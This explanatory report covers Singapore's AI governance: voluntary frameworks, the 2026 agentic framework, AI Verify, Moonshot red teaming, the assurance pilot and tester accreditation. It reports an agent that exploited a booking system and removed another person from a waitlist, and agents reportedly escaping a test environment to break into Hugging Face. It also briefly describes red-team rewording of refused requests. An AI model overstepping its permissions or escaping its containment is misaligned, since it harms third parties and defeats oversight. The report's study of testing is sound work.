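All of this is voluntary, so the developer may refuse to share its test results, the retailer may launch without testing, and neither has to report the accident. The indemnities the framework mentions are for copyright claims and would not help the customer, who would have to rely on contract and negligence law. In the question about Grok, Cai also asked how the government would audit AI models for compliance with the framework. MDDI replied that testing standards were unfinished, and auditing will be hard until they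 are complete.

Allen and colleagues describe a comparison of six jurisdictions that one of them co-wrote. It found a significant gap in how Singapore's approach upholds users' rights and control, though the approach was strong on testing models and was the only one to cover toxic output fully.

### How the 2026 framework extends this to agents

AI agents act through software tools, so they can take wrong actions as well as give wrong answers. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, first published in January 2026, is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. This makes it narrower than the 2024 framework and much more practical. Its four parts cover limiting risks at the outset, keeping people accountable, putting technical controls in place and helping users act responsibly.

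If the appliance retailer let its chatbot issue refunds, it would first assess how much damage a wrong refund could do and whether it could reverse one. It would then give the agent access only to the systems it needed. IMDA prefers hard limits to instructions because an agent may not follow its prompt, so the payment system should block refunds above a set amount. An employee should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and the retailer should test the whole process, introduce it gradually and keep logs. The retailer should also tell customers at the start of the conversation that they are dealing with an agent, and give them a human to contact if something goes wrong.

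In one case study, Dayos, a software company in Singapore, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. Its agent handles the safest 60%, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent isn't used for the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

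IMDA issued version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and made further updates on 5 June. The new version covers risks that arise when several agents interact, such as pricing agents at rival companies drifting towards higher prices. It also has more on automation bias, the tendency to trust a system because it has usually been right. Companies can track how quickly reviewers respond to an agent's proposals and how often they reject them, since very fast approvals and very few rejections may mean reviewers are not checking carefully.

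The May version also separates companies that provide agent platforms from those that build applications on them. It advises deployers to settle in their contracts who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider a project if gaps remain. This advice is more useful than the 2024 text, but it still depends on what a supplier will agree to. It is also unclear how much legal protection a company gains by following it. When Cai asked in August what standard of care applied to deployers of agents, MDDI referred to the framework's advice on oversight and risk management but did not say whether following it would be enough.

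### How many companies follow the frameworks

IMDA measures AI use, which reached 14.5% of small and medium-sized firms and 62.5% of larger ones in 2024, according to Techgoondu's *Amid worries of a bubble, Singapore grows AI adoption* (2025). Nobody seems to have published how many of those firms have read or followed an AI governance framework.

Surveys of company governance are a poor substitute. TechNode Global reports that 47% of Singapore businesses in one study had a documented responsible AI framework. The study appears to be a PwC survey that had 30 respondents from Singapore, according to The Edge Singapore. If so, the figure represents about 14 companies, whose frameworks may not resemble IMDA's. EY (2025) found in a separate survey of executives that 43% in Singapore were actively investing in governance frameworks for newer AI technologies, compared with 50% worldwide.

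The largest study, Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), produced with UNESCO, covers almost 3,000 companies worldwide. Only 13% said they aligned their strategy with a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those that cited one named the EU's AI Act, according to Altiorem's summary of the study. That may suggest that companies pay more attention to rules with fines attached, although the size of the EU market could also explain it.

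Most of the companies known to have applied Singapore's guidance came forward themselves. The first collection of case studies, in 2020, featured eight organisations, including DBS Bank, HSBC and Visa, according to its sequel, *Volume 2*, from Singapore's privacy regulator, the PDPC. The case studies show that the guidance is workable for organisations with the staff to carry it out.

They also illustrate the main objection to guidance without penalties, that it mostly reaches companies already willing to follow it. A careless retailer is unlikely to volunteer as a case study. According to MOM's *Written Answer to PQ on Strengthening Safeguards for Employment-Related AI* (2026), Patrick Tay, a member of Parliament, asked in May 2026 whether the government would consider compulsory risk assessments and penalties for AI used in employment, "instead of relying on voluntary frameworks".

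Defenders reply that regulators, customers and procurement give the guidance force. According to the Civil Service College, the guidelines for finance and health are closely aligned with IMDA's original framework, so a bank's supervisor looks for much the same things. Large customers can also set terms that vendors must accept to win their business. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, by default confines the AI agents in software it buys to the vendor's own system.

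This reply is convincing for banks, hospitals and the companies that sell to them. It is much less convincing for the appliance retailer, which has no AI regulator and whose customers can't tell whether it tested its chatbot. The government could use procurement to influence some of the remaining companies, but neither framework makes compliance a condition of government contracts, and many small firms never bid for them.

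## How AI Verify and its successors test AI systems

A company that follows Singapore's frameworks may still have to convince customers and regulators that it does, and IMDA built AI Verify to help companies produce the evidence. IMDA released a version for traditional AI in 2022 and has since added tools for chatbots and AI agents. Neither AI Verify nor the later tools certify that an AI system is safe.

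### AI Verify step by step

AI Verify combines a checklist about how a company works with software that tests its model. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* groups the checklist under 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and benefit to society and the environment. The current version has 106 checks, up from 85 in 2023.

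Each check describes a process and the evidence for it. Under transparency, for example, the company should have an in-house policy on what it tells consumers about its AI, and the evidence is the policy document. The company answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can add its reasons. A "yes" shows that the document exists, but not that staff follow it. The company can complete the checks itself or bring in an outside assessor.

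For the technical tests, the company uploads its model and a set of test data, according to AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*. The software treats the model as a black box, examining only its inputs and outputs. The explainability test ranks the inputs, such as income or age, by their influence on the model's predictions. The robustness test alters the data and measures how far accuracy falls. The fairness test compares the model's errors across groups of people.

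In 2023 the AI Verify software could test models trained on examples with known answers to sort cases into categories or predict a number. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* describes a later version that works on tables of data and on images.

The following numbers are invented to show how a fairness test works. A lender has a model that predicts which borrowers will default. The lender tests the model on old records of 500 men and 500 women, so it already knows who repaid.

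| Illustrative figures | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 400 | 450 |
| Defaulted | 100 | 50 |
| Model predicted default | 100 | 50 |
| Model predicted default, but the borrower repaid | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong predictions as a share of all predicted defaults | 20% | 30% |
| Wrong predictions as a share of all who repaid | 5% | 3.3% |

The fifth row shows the false discovery rate, one of the measures AI Verify offers. By that measure, the gap is ten percentage points and the model looks unfair to women. In the last row, men do worse, because men who would have repaid are more likely to be turned down than women who would have repaid. Both calculations are correct. The company chooses the measure, with help from a decision tree in the software, and decides how big a gap it will accept.

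AI Verify sets no pass mark for fairness or anything else. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) explains that the toolkit does not define ethical standards. This makes some sense, since an error rate that is fine for film recommendations could be unacceptable for loans, but it makes the final report easy to misread. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023), which uses a mock credit model, records 32 checks as "yes", 29 as "no" and 24 as "not applicable". It also says that all three technical tests ran successfully, which means only that the software finished them. The report comments on the fall in the mock model's accuracy from 50% to 26% on altered data, but does not point out that 50% is no better than a coin toss.

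### Why generative AI needed other tools

The 2023 toolkit could not test generative AI. The lender's test works because every borrower either repaid or didn't. A chatbot's answer can be good or bad in many ways, and two good answers may have few words in common. A company building on a closed model also has no model file to upload, because the developer keeps it.

In 2024, the foundation released Project Moonshot, a toolkit for testing applications built on large language models. It combines benchmarks with automated red teaming and puts the results in a standard report, according to a brochure from the AI Verify Foundation (2024). The appliance retailer from the previous section could use both on its chatbot. A benchmark might contain 300 questions about household chemicals, scored by the share of safe answers. The retailer could rerun it after every update and compare scores. But customers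 will phrase their questions differently, and the model's developer may have trained it on published test questions.

In red teaming, a second program would try to get the chatbot to give dangerous advice, perhaps by asking for it as part of a story, and reword the request if the chatbot refused. This can expose failures that no fixed list includes. But it gives little indication of how often an ordinary customer would encounter them, so the retailer also needs the benchmark.

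IMDA extended the AI Verify checklist to generative AI in May 2025. It also published a document matching the checklist to American guidance on the same risks, so that companies working in both countries can reuse some of their evidence, according to a notice from the AI Verify Foundation.

### Who runs the AI Verify Foundation

The AI Verify Foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA. It says it began in June 2023 with seven premier members: IMDA itself, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI centre owned by the state investor Temasek. By 2025 it had 200 member organisations, according to its *What's next?*. As its parent, IMDA presumably has the final say over the foundation's direction, but it is hard to tell from outside how much the six companies influence what the tools test.

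Several members of the AI Verify Foundation have a commercial interest in how AI systems are tested. Google and Microsoft sell the kind of model that Moonshot tests. IBM said when it joined that its AI governance platform supported the framework, according to IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*. Members such as AIQURIS, which appears in AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say*, sell risk and quality services for AI and gain if more companies decide they need them.

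For now, the industry's role is probably more of a strength than a problem. Companies that deploy AI know how it fails, anyone can inspect the open-source code, and the tests have no pass mark that members could lower. The conflict of interest would become much more serious if the government made the tests compulsory, because members would then have helped write the requirements for their own products.

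### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025 the foundation and IMDA launched a pilot to learn how companies could test generative AI in real use. They brought together 17 deployers and 16 specialist testing firms, about half of them based in Singapore. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), each application had to use at least one large language model or similar model and be live or intended to go live. An outside firm had to test the application itself, not just the underlying model or the company's paperwork. Twelve of the applications were for organisations' own staff and five were for outside users.

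One deployer, the large public hospital Changi General Hospital, had an application that read colonoscopy and tissue reports, extracted eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommended follow-up in line with American guidelines. The hospital wanted to use it widely without a person checking every summary, so it needed an automatic check it could trust. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the testing firm SoftServe tried to build one.

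SoftServe used about 100 anonymised reports for which medical experts had written the correct answers. It compared the application's facts, and then its recommendations, with those of the experts. It also turned the guidelines into code to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts. The work took around 30 hours.

Sometimes the application got a fact wrong and still made the right recommendation, because different findings can lead to the same advice. Testing only the final recommendation would have missed these errors, which might change the advice for another patient. The testers also concluded that 100 reports were too few to capture the variety of real ones, and that a medical expert had to stay involved even after the launch, which was not quite what the hospital had hoped for.

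Thirteen of the 17 participants found it hard to get suitable test data, and ready-made benchmarks were little help with questions specific to one business. Most testers used another language model to grade the answers, since people can't read thousands of them, but they still needed people to check the grader. The foundation concluded that human experts were critical at every stage, from choosing the risks and measures to labelling data and interpreting results. For instance, a standard score for summaries may give every fact equal weight, so a doctor is needed to point out that a wrong polyp count makes the whole summary useless.

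IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results. This probably made companies more willing to join, but as a result the pilot produced a lot of information about how to test and almost none about how safe the 17 applications were.

The Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a permanent programme, followed the pilot. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange @ ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The total probably includes the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13. One of the newer applications is a chatbot that gives children and teenagers emotional support.

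### Starter kits and accredited testers

IMDA turned the lessons into a voluntary starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The 2025 draft covered four risks: made-up facts, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack. IMDA released the kit in January 2026, and Moonshot now includes its tests.

A second kit, for AI agents, came out on 14 October 2026. It has companies check which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, gave the example of an agent in Australia that was told to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got closer to a place in the class might have counted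 this as a success.

Companies without testing staff can hire specialists but may struggle to judge which are competent. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) announced an accreditation scheme to address this. The foundation accredited the first five firms in October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had been testers in the pilot, where a Resaro representative was among those calling for accreditation.

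AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that accreditation lasts a year and covers only specific kinds of testing. It applies to the tester, not the products tested. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns that an accredited firm's assessment does not guarantee safety and does not cover changes made afterwards. The published criteria include technical skill, track record and finances, but they don't separately mention independence from the client, who normally pays the tester. Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, and many countries have rules to limit this conflict of interest.

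Two testers can also get different results from the same system. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). If other countries adopt it, test reports should become easier to compare.

### "Nutrition labels" for AI products

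Few consumers will read a test report. In May 2026 MDDI (2026) told Parliament that it was exploring "nutrition labels" to explain what an AI application can and can't do, and was consulting the companies that provide such applications. Later that month Teo told Reuters that Singapore might start with a voluntary scheme and see how well the labels worked "before deciding to take the next step", as Malay Mail (2026) reports.

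The talks appear to have led to IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, published on 20 July according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore new transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots* (2026). Under the guidelines, a deployer should publish an information card that explains what the chatbot is for, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data and how to report a problem. The card needs at least one specific statement on each of these topics. For example, a warning that the chatbot makes factual errors would be specific enough, but "We take safety seriously" would not.

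That is a low standard, and a deployer could meet it without publishing any test results. IMDA argues that one safety threshold for all chatbots may be impractical because their risks vary so much, and that the public can at least hold deployers to their stated commitments. It also suggests that sector regulators could build on the guidelines.

In September Cassandra Lee, a member of Parliament, asked whether the government would make disclosure compulsory for sensitive uses, such as those involving health or children. MDDI (2026) replied that it would weigh the same factors it had given in July for regulating high-risk AI. It did not say what results from the voluntary cards would lead it to make disclosure mandatory, or when it would review the cards.

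### What a good result shows

A good result is evidence that one version of one application handled the chosen risks well under test conditions. The strength of that evidence depends partly on the number of tests. Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred cases. If a chatbot answers 300 questions without a serious error, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1%. A service with 10,000 conversations a day could still have nearly 100 failures daily. This estimate also assumes that the test questions resemble what real users ask.

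Rare failures take far more testing to find. Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, writes in the pilot's main report that about 10,000 prompts per type of risk are needed to catch a one-in-10,000 failure with 99.99% confidence. That estimate is too low, because 10,000 prompts would have only a 63% chance of triggering the failure even once. Reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000.

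No number of tests on the retailer's chatbot can show that the frontier model underneath is safe, because the tests cover washing machines and refunds, while the same model may also write software or control an agent with access to other companies' systems. Such tests would not have revealed the danger that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, when it reported that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

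*How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, points out that a model with excellent benchmark scores can still fail once a company connects it to its own data and filters. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws a related lesson from fields such as medicine and aviation, where testing improved safety because it tracked real-world risks. Singapore's focus on testing applications is therefore sensible for a country with many deployers and few frontier developers, but it leaves testing of the most dangerous capabilities largely to others.

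Singapore tries to narrow that gap through research. Its AI Safety Institute evaluates models as well as applications, and in February 2025 the government announced a joint testing report with Japan, according to MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025). In April 2025 Singapore hosted a meeting of AI researchers, including some from the United States and China, which led to the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. The document sets out research problems in three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release.

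The Consensus is a research agenda and binds no company or government. It may still help, because better methods for testing frontier models would be useful to Singapore whoever develops them. In May 2026 Teo said there had been offers of funding for the projects the Consensus prioritised, but she gave no amounts. Researchers also need access to the models, and Teo acknowledged in the same speech that countries may come to rely on systems they "cannot fully inspect". She asked developers to be more open about their systems' capabilities and safeguards, but Singapore has no general AI law that would require them to be.
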